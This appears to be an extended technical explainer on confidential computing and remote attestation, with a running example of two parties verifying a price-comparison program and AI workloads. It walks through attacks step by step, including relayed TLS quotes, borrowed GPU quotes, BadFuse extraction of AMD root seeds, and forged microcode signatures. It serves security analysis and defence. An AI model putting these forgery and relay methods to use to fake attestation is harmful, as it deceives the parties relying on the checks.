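The main limitation of EXIA is that the relying party has to know every input. This is realistic for training on a public dataset, or for a service with a single user. In the negotiation, A would need to know B's reserve price to calculate the expected hash, which defeats the purpose of the program. A also could not predict every web page or message that an agent will read. EXIA does not detect bugs triggered by legitimate inputs either, which Huang and colleagues consider a reliability problem rather than a security one.

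### Proving that an operation ran

A proof of execution is evidence that a particular operation ran and that nothing else wrote its output. Researchers developed the idea mainly for microcontrollers, but Chantasantitam and colleagues have built EVOLVE, a version for Intel TDX. One use is to detect when a provider's server sends a request to a smaller model than the customer asked for.

When the developer compiles the program, EVOLVE changes it so that every call whose destination is computed at run time, and almost every instruction that writes to memory, passes through a monitor in the VM's firmware. The monitor keeps four flags, which record whether the requested operation started, whether it finished, and whether any forbidden writes or calls occurred. It puts the flags in the quote with the input and output. The relying party accepts the output only if all four flags are good.

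On average, requests took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks, and the worst case was 3.73 times as long. Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, so models that do more calculation between writes slow down less. One of the larger neural networks took only 1.31 times as long.

These models were still very small, and the largest occupied 29 megabytes. EVOLVE works only for programs that run without an operating system kernel, and it cannot monitor what a GPU writes. It therefore cannot yet cover a large language model on a GPU, let alone an agent with a browser and other tools. The price-comparison program is a better candidate because it is tiny and needs neither a kernel nor a GPU. If A and B agreed on a version with such a monitor, A could check that the published comparison program had produced the answer. EVOLVE does not address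 side channels, so the monitor would not prevent B from reading the prices through one.

### The moment after the last check

All of these methods provide evidence only about the past. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues state explicitly that RATA can show how long a program has been unchanged but does not prevent later changes.

Suppose A accepts the quote at 10:10 and sends its price at 10:11. If an attacker takes over the program in between, A has sent its price to something it never checked. A can request another quote at 10:12, and a good runtime record may reveal the change, but B already has the price. More frequent quotes would shorten the gap between check and sending but not remove it. At the speed Jin and colleagues measured, B could produce roughly ten quotes a second, and a program can copy a price in far less than the tenth of a second between them.

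A quote offers some assurance about the future if the measured code limits what can happen next. A VM with a verified disk, no way to load new files and no remote login will probably still be running the same program a minute later. This depends on the hardware protections holding and on the program having no bug that B can exploit, which is more likely for a few hundred lines of code than for a complete agent.

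A can also wait for a second quote before signing the deal, and refuse to sign if the record shows that anything changed during the comparison. This reduces the risk of acting on a doctored result, but it cannot protect the price, which A had to send before the second quote existed.

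## Is the attested machine the one at the other end?

Suppose the published program is running in a sound TEE and nobody has changed it since launch. A still needs to know that this TEE belongs to the machine it is talking to. In a relay attack, B uses a third machine, C, that really does run the published program:

1. A sends B a fresh nonce and asks for a quote.
2. B forwards the nonce to C.
3. C returns a genuine quote containing the nonce and the program's measurement.
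4. B passes the quote to A as its own.
5. A finds nothing wrong and sends its reserve price to B, whose machine runs a different program.

C behaves correctly, answering B as it would any other client. It could be a server that B rents or somebody else's public service. In 2008, the computer scientist Bryan Parno described this as the cuckoo attack, in which malware on a PC passes the user's challenge to a security chip in another computer. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), an early design for adding SGX quotes to encrypted connections, warned of the same attack.

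The nonce and the measurement don't help A, because both are correct. The usual defence is to include C's public key in the quote, so that B can forward messages encrypted to that key but cannot read them. This works only if C's private key stays secret and A's software uses the key from the quote.

### How attested TLS ties a quote to a connection

Most programs do not encrypt messages directly to the key in a quote. They use TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, and attested TLS adds a quote to it. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. The client picks a secret number x and sends gˣ, and the server picks a secret number y and sends gʸ. Both can then compute

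shared secret = gˣʸ

but an eavesdropper who sees only gˣ and gʸ cannot. The keys that encrypt the conversation come from this shared secret. The server also has a signing key, whose public half appears in its certificate. It signs the handshake with the private half to show who it is, but that key plays no part in encrypting the data.

Many designs put the certificate's public key in the quote. If B gets C's signing key, B can choose its own y, sign the handshake as C and present C's quote. A then shares a secret with B. B can read the price, forward it to C over a separate connection and return C's genuine answer, so A sees nothing unusual.

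Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, analysed designs that produce the quote during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a tool that searches for attacks on a protocol while assuming that the encryption is unbreakable. Roughly, they required the connection on which the client accepts a quote to have the same secret as the connection on which the server issued it. They tested seven kinds of data that a server could put in its quote to tie it to the connection, and none prevented relay attacks.

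| Data in the quote | Where it was used |
|---|---|
| Random number from the client's TLS handshake | Meta's Private Processing, as of July 2026 |
| Separate attestation nonce | No system named |
| Early exporter, a value derived from the client's opening message | No system named |
| Server's public key | No system named |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No system named |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
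| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier draft standard at the IETF |

Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp. In the version that used only the client's random number, the attacker could forward that number to a genuine machine, as in the five steps above, and needed no stolen key. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed the system, without using formal methods, and did not find the attack.

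When the quote contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. The early exporter adds little protection, because the client sends its opening message before the server has contributed anything. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reports that all the designs fail once the server's private key leaks.

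### How much does the stolen key matter?

The relay adds nothing for an attacker who can read A's price from C's memory, but an attacker can often steal C's signing key without being able to do that. Several of the side-channel and fault attacks described earlier extract a signing key by exploiting how signing works, and would not reveal an arbitrary number elsewhere in memory. The key may also leak without any attack on the TEE, for example if an operator generates it elsewhere and loads it into the VM.

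An attacker might also be able to guess a key that software generated from poor random numbers. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, point to a flaw in some AMD Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. They do not claim that any attested TLS system generated a guessable key this way.

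The damage from a stolen key depends on how long the key stays in use. If a service uses one signing key for months, B can steal it once and then use an ordinary computer to impersonate the service on every new connection. Cocos AI, a platform for computing on several parties' private data, creates a new key for every connection, so B would have to extract each one before the handshake with A's software timed out.

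The public vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, covers only Cocos AI's software, although press reports also linked the vulnerability to Meta and Edgeless Systems. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates its severity 7.5 out of 10, classes the attack as local and highly complex, and says no complete workaround is available.

Sardar and colleagues compare this score with 5.9 for Fabricked and 5.3 for BadRAM, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is misleading because the attack on Cocos AI starts with a stolen key, and the attacker may need one of those lower-scored hardware attacks to steal it. TEE.fail, which produced forged quotes from a fully updated Intel server, has no score.

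Some attacks reported later need no stolen key and are more worrying in practice. In August 2026, Cocos AI published two advisories with a severity of 9.1. According to one, Cocos AI's software could accept an AMD quote even when the field that should tie the quote to the connection was empty or missing. A relying party using that software would have had no protection against relays, however well the protocol was designed.

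### Replies and repairs

In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI's developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept the analysis. They reply that their protocol is secure as long as the private key never leaves the TEE, but agree that it should not depend on a single assumption. They plan to tie the attestation quote to the handshake's secrets and then look into attestation after the handshake.

Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake. Both ends of a finished TLS connection can derive a value from its secrets, called an exporter. In simplified form, C would put this in its quote:

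quote data = hash(nonce, exporter)

B has one connection to A and another to C. The connections have different secrets and therefore different exporters, so the exporter in C's quote will not match the one A computes, even if B has C's signing key. B cannot choose the exporter in the quote, because C's measured software calculates it. A must withhold its price until it has checked the quote, because the connection is already open by then.

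A quote produced during the handshake cannot include a value derived from the keys that will encrypt the data, because those keys do not exist yet. Sardar and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a quote can match a connection: the shared secret, the keys that protect the rest of the handshake, and the keys that protect the data. They think a quote produced during the handshake can reach the second level at most.

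The IETF has a working group, SEAT, on combining attestation with TLS. The IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), a draft meant to guide the group's work, lists a cryptographic tie to the connection and fresh evidence among the essential goals. Proposals differ on how to achieve them. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) keeps a quote in the handshake and adds the option of further quotes later. In a draft that gives their own view and not the IETF's, Sardar and colleagues object that the handshake part still includes no shared secret and is made unnecessary by the later quotes. Their alternative was still undergoing formal analysis when Sardar presented it in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*.

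Vendors have started to change their approach anyway. The Confidential Computing Consortium's project archived its code in July 2026, and in September the company Privasys moved two of its products to attestation after the handshake. That month, Sardar and colleagues still counted both Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable.

*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) proposes that A instead check the TEE's attestation before opening any connection, give the TEE a secret, and then use that secret to set up the connection. A machine that had not passed attestation would not have the secret. Van Lare's employer, Anjuna, sells a product that works this way. The method still needs a safe way to deliver the secret, and it fails if the secret leaks from the TEE, so it has much the same weakness as the designs it would replace.

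*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair that works without changing existing programs. Its system, TLSLatch, attests that the value gʸ in the current connection came from inside the VM. A small program on the client's computer holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds. Stealing the certificate's signing key is no longer enough for B, who would also need this connection's y.

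In tests with a server using Hygon's CSV, a Chinese TEE for virtual machines, small requests took 56.9% to 65.5% less time with TLSLatch than with an open-source gateway that wraps the whole connection in a second encrypted tunnel. Requests of 64 megabytes took 43.8% to 82.4% less time with TLSLatch than with Alibaba's confidential AI service, which encrypts the data a second time.

Gu, Chen and colleagues also distinguish two ways to carry out this kind of relay. The attacker can copy a key out of a TEE, or run a genuine TEE that the client's policy accepts and extract its data. TLSLatch blocks the copying of a certificate key, but it does not help if B runs the published program on its own server and reads the price with an interposer, because A is then connected to the machine that produced the quote.

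### GPUs need a second quote

Large AI models run on GPUs, so the quote from the main processor covers only part of the machine. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode depends on a confidential VM, which negotiates encryption keys with the GPU. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware when it starts, and it signs its own quote with a key derived from an identity burned into the chip. A relying party therefore has to check two quotes from two manufacturers.

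NVIDIA has published little about how this works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues pieced the design together from patents, talks and their own experiments on an H100 GPU. They added monitoring code to the open-source parts of the driver and intercepted calls to the closed parts, but could not observe the GPU's firmware directly. They identified three small processors inside the GPU that share the security work. One validates the firmware, one negotiates keys with the VM, and one appears to produce the quote.

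The sources disagree about which processor handles attestation. A 2023 NVIDIA talk assigned it to the processor that validates the firmware, while the patents assign it to the third processor. The researchers think NVIDIA probably moved the function as the design developed, and say the change doesn't affect security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. Still, the discrepancy shows how little an outsider can confirm. The researchers say the closed design makes it hard to judge whether the system meets the requirements of confidential computing. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

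A GPU's memory sits in the same package as its processor, so unlike a server's main memory, it has no slot for an interposer. The GPU holds code and data there unencrypted while it works, and the threat model excludes attackers who open the package and probe the connections. Gu, Valdez and colleagues consider such probing difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

TEE.fail's authors did not need to attack the GPU. As described earlier, Chuang and colleagues borrowed a GPU quote from another computer, while their own workload ran without protection. In the negotiation, B would do the following:

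1. B runs its model on an ordinary, unprotected GPU.
2. B signs a false TDX quote with a key stolen from an Intel server.
3. B forwards A's nonce to a computer with a genuine GPU in confidential mode and gets back a genuine quote.
4. A checks both quotes, and both pass.

The GPU's quote shows that such a GPU exists and is in the right mode, but not that B's model is running on it. The software in the VM is supposed to link the two by checking the GPU's quote and sending data only over the encrypted channel it set up with that GPU. A genuine TDX quote would show that this software was present. Once B can forge the TDX quote, nothing connects the GPU to the workload, and the GPU's quote adds no security.

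This matters for any agreement that relies on GPU quotes to show which model is running or how much computing a party is doing. A party could collect quotes from real, idle GPUs and present them for work done elsewhere. Checking more GPU quotes would not reveal the substitution if the CPU quotes were false.

### Proving where a machine is

B's own building is the easiest place to attach an interposer, so the relying party could insist on a server that somebody else guards. An ordinary quote does not show who guards the server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain on TEEs, gives an example. Google publishes the firmware that its confidential VMs use, so the engineer could run it on a server in a basement and get a TDX quote that looks exactly like one from Google's data centre.

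Five schemes try to supply the missing evidence. They all get an outside party to vouch for a particular machine.

AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) replaces the chip's own signing key. AMD keeps a secret seed for each cloud company that registers with it, and uses the seed to derive keys for that company's servers. A quote signed with such a key shows that it came from one of that company's servers.

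Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements rely on a list of machines. Each Intel server has an identifier that also appears in the certificate accompanying its quotes. The owner signs a statement containing the identifier, and the relying party checks that it matches the one in the certificate. Resetting the server to its factory state changes the identifier and invalidates old endorsements, so somebody who stole a key earlier cannot use it under the new identity. The Ritual engineer had written earlier that the tools were not yet available, but Sakurai reports that Intel now ships them with its attestation software.

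Sakurai's own scheme, TEE Anchor, applies the same idea to several makers' chips. An organization reads the permanent identifier of each processor it owns and signs a certificate for it. The scheme uses this identifier because attestation keys change with every security update. The organization can withdraw a certificate when it sells a server or suspects tampering, without waiting for the chip maker.

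Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) uses a TPM, which is a security chip or its software equivalent. The TEE's quote attests to a key in a software TPM on the host, and the cloud company certifies that this TPM belongs to it. Some versions also use a quote from the server's physical TPM.

The table compares these four. DCEA's times are for producing the TPM's quote, and TEE Anchor's are for the additional check.

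| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Works with | Added time | What it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD SEV-SNP | Little or none, because the key replaces the usual one | Tampering by the company's staff |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel SGX and TDX | Probably a few milliseconds, as for TEE Anchor | A dishonest owner or member of its staff |
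| DCEA | The cloud company, through a TPM | TEEs on hosts with a suitable TPM | About 300 ms with a software TPM, 550 ms with a physical one | Tampering by staff, attacks on the TPM |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization the relying party accepts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA | 5.2 ms on TDX, 5.5 ms on SGX | Tampering by staff or before delivery |

Sakurai measured TEE Anchor's times on rented cloud machines, but tested the Arm version only in an emulator because no production hardware existed. Speed differences matter to a service that checks thousands of connections a minute. But A checks one machine before one negotiation, so even half a second is negligible. A should therefore choose mainly based on who vouches.

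The fifth scheme, Proof of Cloud, is for cases where the cloud company will not vouch for its machines. It relies on witnesses instead, so the relying party must trust that the witnesses identified the machine correctly. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are responding to TEE.fail by adopting location checks or lists of approved processors.

### What a list of trusted machines can prevent

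Suppose A accepts only machines on a cloud company's list. If B steals the attestation key from its own server, A can still trace the forged quotes to that server's identifier, which is not on the list, and will reject them. A will also reject B's quotes if B uses DDRop to give its own VM a false measurement. A list therefore blocks the most serious attacks in B's own building, even though it doesn't fix the hardware flaw.

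TEE Anchor does not block an ordinary relay. If B rents a server from the cloud company, runs the published program on it and forwards A's nonce there, the quote will come from a listed machine and A's check will succeed. A therefore still needs a quote tied to the connection. Sakurai's claim that TEE Anchor defeats relayed quotes applies to a different case, in which B combines a quote from its own machine with a certificate for someone else's machine. The list makes key theft harder, because B would have to extract the rented server's key without physical access to the server.

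B could also tamper with a server before the cloud company puts it on the list. Anyone who stole the server's attestation key during delivery could later sign quotes from anywhere, and those quotes would carry an approved identifier. Sakurai leaves this problem to the organization, which can reset its Intel servers when it installs them.

A also needs a source for the list that it can trust. Sardar and colleagues report that participants in the IETF's discussions have asked how a relying party can learn which identifiers are legitimate, and Sakurai treats distributing the certificates as a separate problem. A cannot rely on a list that B supplies, so it must get the organization's root certificate from a source that B does not control, just as it must for AMD's or Intel's.

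### Back to trusting an operator

Besides controlling physical access to the machine, the operator may supply some of the software that runs on it. The Ritual engineer found that Google signs its VM firmware but publishes neither the source code nor a way to reproduce the build, so A can confirm that the firmware is Google's without knowing what it does. On Microsoft's Azure, the processor's launch measurement covers Microsoft's layer of software beneath the customer's operating system, and outsiders cannot match the running version to the published source.

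The host also gives each VM tables that describe the hardware, and these can contain code that the VM's kernel executes. The BadAML attack used such tables to read and write a VM's protected memory. According to the engineer, Google does not publish signed reference values for them, so a relying party cannot tell a harmless table from a malicious one. A customer of such a service has to trust the operator's software as well as its guards, although TEEs are meant to make that unnecessary.

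B could not easily get past Google's physical security, which includes armed guards and biometric checks. The engineer thinks relying on a data centre's security is the most practical option at present. Dionna Glaze, a former worker on Google's confidential VMs quoted by the engineer, goes further and calls it a mistake to try to remove the host from the trusted parties at all. She thinks the technology is useful because it makes handing over customers' data under compulsion too expensive for a cloud company.

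Using several operators only partly reduces this dependence. A and B could run the price comparison with two cloud companies and refuse to sign unless the answers agree. One honest operator would then be enough to expose a false result. But both operators' servers would hold the reserve prices, and a leak from either would reveal them. Adding operators therefore makes the prices less secure, though it would help with an agreement about what an AI system is doing, where a false result is the main danger.

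If A and B both trust a cloud company, that company could run the comparison on an ordinary server with no TEE. The TEE still adds some protection, because an administrator cannot read the prices from a terminal, and somebody would have to open the server or exploit a flaw. But A wanted attestation so that it would not have to rely on whoever runs the machine. Every scheme for proving a machine's location requires A to rely on an operator, an owner or a witness again, and the quote does not help A judge that party's honesty.

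## What rests on the chip makers' keys?

Even if A trusts the company that guards B's server, all of A's checks depend on a certificate from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. A has no other evidence that the chip is genuine. The maker also decides whether a chip still counts as secure after somebody finds a flaw in it.

### From the root key to the quote

The three makers arrange their keys in much the same way. A root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies a key for one machine. The machine's key either signs quotes directly or certifies another key that signs them.

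| Link | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX | NVIDIA GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the chain | AMD's root key | Intel's SGX root key | NVIDIA's root key |
| Key for one machine | Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) | Provisioning certification key | Identity key burned into the GPU |
| Key that signs the quote | The VCEK itself | Attestation key in the quoting enclave | A key derived from the GPU's identity |
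| Origin of the machine's secret | A seed that AMD fuses into the chip | A key that Intel fuses into the chip, or root keys that a server's processors share | An identity that NVIDIA burns into the chip |

AMD keeps its root key in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices for storing keys. AMD uses the root key only to certify one intermediate key for each processor family, according to Asad and colleagues.

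In an older version of SGX attestation, the relying party sent each quote to Intel, which replied whether it was valid. Sharemind's *Intel SGX Remote Attestation* describes the current method, in which A can download Intel's certificates from time to time and check quotes itself. Scarlata, Johnson and colleagues describe tools that let other companies build their own attestation services. Intel then takes no part in the individual checks, but it still has to certify every machine.

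A maker that keeps a copy of a chip's secret can sign quotes in that chip's name. Intel stores every chip's root provisioning key in databases after a secure offline facility generates it, according to Morphisms' *Key Derivation*. Each chip also has a root seal key, which protects data that enclaves save to disk, but Intel doesn't keep a copy of it, according to a reply to essencejay on Intel's support forum. Processors in a multi-processor server share platform root keys, and Intel's *Services to Meet Today’s Heightened Security Demands* describes a service for registering these keys with Intel.

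AMD probably holds similar copies. Its certificate service issues a certificate for any chip given the chip's identifier and firmware versions, so it must be able to work out the matching public key. This suggests that AMD kept the seeds or something derived from them. AMD certainly keeps the seeds for the VLEK, the alternative key it offers to cloud companies.

### How AMD ties the key to the firmware version

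AMD's first confidential VMs had one fixed signing key per chip. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key, and forge a quote that showed the newest version. With SEV-SNP, AMD made the key depend on the firmware version to prevent this.

The chip starts from its root seed and hashes it repeatedly. A shortened version with five hashes would look like this, where each arrow is one hash:

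S5 (root seed) → S4 → S3 → S2 → S1 → S0

Newer firmware receives a value from nearer the start of the chain.

| Firmware version | Hashes applied to the root seed | Value it receives | Other values it can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | S5 | S4, S3, S2, S1, S0 |
| 4 | 1 | S4 | S3, S2, S1, S0 |
| 3 | 2 | S3 | S2, S1, S0 |
| 2 | 3 | S2 | S1, S0 |
| 1 | 4 | S1 | S0 |
| 0 | 5 | S0 | None |

Suppose version 2 has a flaw that lets B run its own code on the Secure Processor. AMD fixes the flaw in version 3, and A stops accepting anything older. B can reinstall version 2 and steal S2. It can then compute S1 and S0 from S2 and forge quotes for versions 0, 1 and 2, but A rejects all of these. B needs S3 to forge a quote for version 3. S2 is the hash of S3, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse the hash.

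AMD deliberately let newer firmware compute the older values. After an update, AMD's certificate service needs time to make the new certificates available, and in the meantime the machine can keep signing with the previous version's key.

The real chain has 256 values, numbered 255 to 0. On EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, the chip runs the procedure three times, once each for the Secure Processor's bootloader, its SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode. Changing any of the three version numbers produces a different signing key.

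All of this protection depends on the root seed, because anyone who has it can compute every other value. AMD intended only the chip's permanent startup code to read the seed.

### Extracting the root seed by software

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, which Muyan Shen and Yu Qin published in May 2026, describes a two-stage attack that extracts the root seed from a Milan server without opening it.

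In the first stage, MilanLaunchy, the attacker gets code running on the Secure Processor. AMD had distributed some Milan firmware in encrypted form and signed the encrypted version, so the signature did not guarantee what the chip would get after decryption. By substituting a different key, an attacker could make genuine signed firmware decrypt to something else. Almost all of the result would be garbage, but Shen and Qin needed to control only the first instruction, which made the processor jump to their own code. Finding a suitable key took a few minutes on average.

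AMD had announced the decryption flaw in 2021 without technical details. It could not change the permanent startup code or stop a Milan chip from accepting old bootloaders. Instead it stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the bootloader's version number. An attacker could still go back to the old firmware, but AMD's hash chain was working as intended at this point, so the chip would then supply only the value for the lowest version.

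The second stage, BadFuse, gets around the chain by attacking the fuses that hold the seed. A fuse is a switch that stores one bit and can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The startup code blocks reads of the seed's fuses after loading them, but the researchers found that they could still write to the fuses.

The attacker could then recover the seed one bit at a time by setting a bit to 1, restarting the machine, and checking whether the chip's signing key has changed. If the key has changed, the bit was 0, and otherwise it was already 1. For a four-bit seed of 0110, the key would change only after the first and fourth attempts.

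The real seed has 256 bits, so the attacker has to restart the machine 256 times. By the end every bit is 1, and the chip's own signatures no longer match AMD's certificates. But the attacker now knows the original seed and can produce matching signatures on any computer. AMD had designed an error check that would have detected the altered seed, but had left it switched off.

A quicker method leaves the seed intact. The attacker writes a fingerprint of its own public key into another set of fuses, so the chip accepts firmware signed by the attacker. The attacker labels this firmware version 255, the highest possible, and the chip supplies the first value in the chain, which would be S5 in the shortened example.

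With either method, the attacker can forge quotes for any program and any firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released. The 2021 voltage attack on the Secure Processor obtained the same kind of secret but required opening the server, whereas BadFuse requires only control of the host and its firmware.

### AMD's answer and what A can do

In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), AMD calls the first stage a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021 and says the attack is not possible on modern Milan firmware. The notice does not mention BadFuse, which Shen and Qin had reported separately on 8 April 2026. AMD replied to that report three weeks later that no action was necessary, because an attacker would first need MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw already disclosed.

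That reply does not help A, because modern firmware blocks MilanLaunchy only while it is installed, and B decides what to install on its own server. B can go back to the 2021 firmware, extract the seed, and then forge quotes that show the latest firmware version. A previous owner could also have extracted the seed before selling the server, and AMD cannot replace the seed with an update.

A should reject every quote from the EPYC 7003 series (Milan) unless it has some other reason to trust everyone who has ever controlled the machine. A can do this easily because AMD uses a different intermediate key for each processor family, and a Milan seed cannot produce a quote that chains to another family's key. The VLEK is no safer on these machines because, as Shen and Qin explain, AMD delivers it to each server over a channel that the chip's own key protects.

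The researchers demonstrated the attack only on Milan, using one processor model. The first stage fails on Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips because they also check a hash of the decrypted firmware. An attacker would need another way to run code on their Secure Processor, and their fuses would also have to be writable. Milan is therefore the only generation that A has to reject because of this attack.

### A signature check that outsiders could pass

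In 2025 Google disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-56161, that allowed outsiders to pass off their own microcode as AMD's. Microcode is the internal program that tells a processor how to carry out its instructions. An AMD processor is supposed to accept microcode updates only if AMD has signed them.

A signature normally covers a short hash of a file, so it is secure only if nobody can make a second file with the same hash. AMD's processors calculated this hash with CMAC, which was designed to let two parties who share a secret key check that nobody has altered a message between them. CMAC isn't a safe hash, because anyone who knows the key can construct a second message with the same result.

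CMAC works through a message in blocks. Leaving aside a detail about the last block, each step is

new value = E(old value XOR block)

where E is encryption with the secret key. A forger who has replaced the earlier blocks will have a different old value. But the forger can calculate both old values and choose the next block to cancel the difference:

forged block = original block XOR original old value XOR forged old value

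The new value is then the same as in the original message, and so is everything that follows.

All Zen processors needed the same key to check AMD's updates, so extracting it from one chip would reveal it for all of them, but the key was already public. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that an old Zen 1 processor used an example key printed in a guide from NIST, the US standards agency. AMD reused that key until at least Zen 4. With it, Google's team could make new public keys that the processor accepted as AMD's, and microcode that matched an existing AMD signature.

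Google's advisory, reproduced by Openwall (2025), reports that the company's team created arbitrary malicious microcode for AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors. An attacker needs administrator rights on the host, which B has. The attack did not require AMD's private key, because the processors did not properly check that the microcode was signed with it.

Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December, and the two companies disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025. The motherboard maker ASUS had partly revealed it about two weeks earlier by mentioning the fix in its release notes. AMD rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10 and warned that it could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of an SEV-SNP VM. AMD did not add Zen 5 to the list of affected processors until 7 April 2025, with a fix for those servers planned for the same month.

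The fix replaced CMAC with a secure hash function and updated the Secure Processor so that the new check is in place before the main cores can load any microcode. This flaw is easier to deal with than BadFuse, although the original mistake was more basic, because A can confirm from a quote that a server has the fix.

### Intel's fuse keys

In August 2024 Mark Ermolov, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted an SGX root provisioning key from an Intel chip. Intel (2024) replied that the key was still encrypted, and that even a decrypted copy would affect only one machine. According to CyberMaterial, Ermolov said that the decryption key was the same in every chip of one microarchitecture.

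On 31 March 2026 he announced that he had extracted that second key, the Global Wrapping Key, from a Gemini Lake chip. Intel (2026) attributes this claim to the researcher but does not dispute it, and confirms that the wrapping key decrypts a chip's own SGX key. If the claim is right, the encryption that Intel relied on in its 2024 reply no longer protects these chips, though an attacker would still have to extract the encrypted key from each one.

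The damage is limited to Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, which Intel sold as inexpensive Pentium Silver and Celeron processors. Intel says that the researcher had physical access to a machine without current updates or the recommended protection, and that TDX is unaffected. Still, a relying party that accepts SGX quotes from any Intel chip could trust a quote forged with a key from one of these cheap PCs. Intel has since made what it calls informational changes to its attestation service, which now refers to an older security advisory for the first affected model.

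### How a flaw becomes a changed status

Makers have two ways to withdraw their approval. They can revoke the certificate of a particular machine, which suits a stolen key. If a flaw affects a whole product line, they can raise the minimum version instead, so that updated machines stay trusted and the others do not. Intel calls this second process TCB recovery. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Intel prepares a fix, which may be new microcode, a BIOS component or a new version of the TDX module.
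2. When Intel discloses the flaw, it publishes signed reference data with the versions that each processor family should have, and issues new certificates.
3. The machine's operator installs the fix and often has to restart the machine.
4. A's software compares the versions in the quote with the reference data and gives the machine a status, such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate".

Intel issues a separate certificate for each security level a machine can reach. As with AMD's hash chain, this prevents an old key from passing for a new one unless somebody has stolen the secret from which both keys are derived.

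Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* explains that new reference data for step 4 becomes the default only 12 months after disclosure. Until then, A receives it only by asking for the "early" data or for a specific release. On 10 February 2026, Intel disclosed the TDX migration flaw that lets a host take over a VM, so the matching reference data becomes the default on 10 February 2027. In December 2026, software with the default setting can therefore still report a machine as up to date when it lacks that fix. The delay gives operators time to update their servers, but it also gives B a year to exploit the flaw.

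AMD leaves more to the relying party, which has to read AMD's notices and set its own minimum versions. Asad and colleagues report that the latest quote format also lists which fixes were active when the VM started and which are active now, so A can check for a particular fix without inferring it from a version number.

*SoK* (van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, 2022), better known as SGX.Fail, examined how long recovery takes in practice. SGX updates often reach users through a new BIOS, which each motherboard maker has to test for each of its products. The study tracked how six makers responded to six well-known vulnerabilities. On average, the makers took about 52 days after a vulnerability was published to offer an update for half of their products. Many owners then had to install the update by hand.

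Intel was slower still to change the status of machines vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak, which researchers disclosed in August 2022. It first planned to do so by March 2023, then brought the date forward to 29 November 2022, but didn't change the status of some popular servers and desktops until January 2023. Vulnerable machines therefore stayed "trusted" for three to five months after the attack became public.

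Van Schaik and colleagues showed that an attacker could use that time to steal a blockchain's master secret. They registered a vulnerable server with Secret Network, which TEE.fail also broke three years later. The network copied its master secret into the server's enclave, and they extracted it along with the machine's attestation key. They could then decrypt the private data of every contract on the network. The network's tokens were worth $150 million in total.

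Sometimes the relying party knows a machine is out of date and accepts it anyway. PowerDVD, a program for playing films on PCs, used SGX to protect the keys to Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. It accepted machines with known, unpatched vulnerabilities because requiring updates would have shut out many paying customers. An AI company that required every business partner to install each update immediately would face the same problem.

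### Why one stolen key goes so far

B can sign any number of quotes with a stolen key, and A cannot see how many B has signed. B could therefore pretend to have a thousand attested machines while owning none. Van Schaik and colleagues built an emulator that runs SGX programs on AMD, Arm and Apple processors and signs their quotes with a leaked Intel key.

The maker can revoke a stolen key only if it learns of the theft. A thief who publishes the key will soon lose the use of it, so B has good reason to keep the theft secret. Relying parties that compared their records might notice one chip apparently running in many places, but quotes do not always identify the chip that signed them. The VLEK certificates that cloud companies can use leave out the chip's identifier, and the older SGX method was designed to hide it.

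Attackers can also exploit revocation. With the older SGX method, each revoked machine slowed every later check. Van Schaik and colleagues calculated that an attacker who published the keys of about 720,000 machines in one group could make a single attestation take an hour. They put the cost at $36 million.

An update makes a stolen key useless if the key belongs to an old version and A insists on a newer one. It does not help if the thief has the root seed, as on Milan. It also does not help at first if the key came from a fully updated machine, like the Intel key that TEE.fail extracted, because A has no newer version to ask for.

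### Could a maker certify a false chip?

B would not have to defeat the maker's protections if the maker helped it. AMD, Intel or NVIDIA could generate a key on an ordinary computer and certify it as belonging to a new chip. With that key, B could forge quotes just as it could with a stolen one. The maker could also use a stored copy of a real chip's secret, or sign special firmware that lets the host read a VM. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that SEV-SNP replaces trust in many parties with trust in one.

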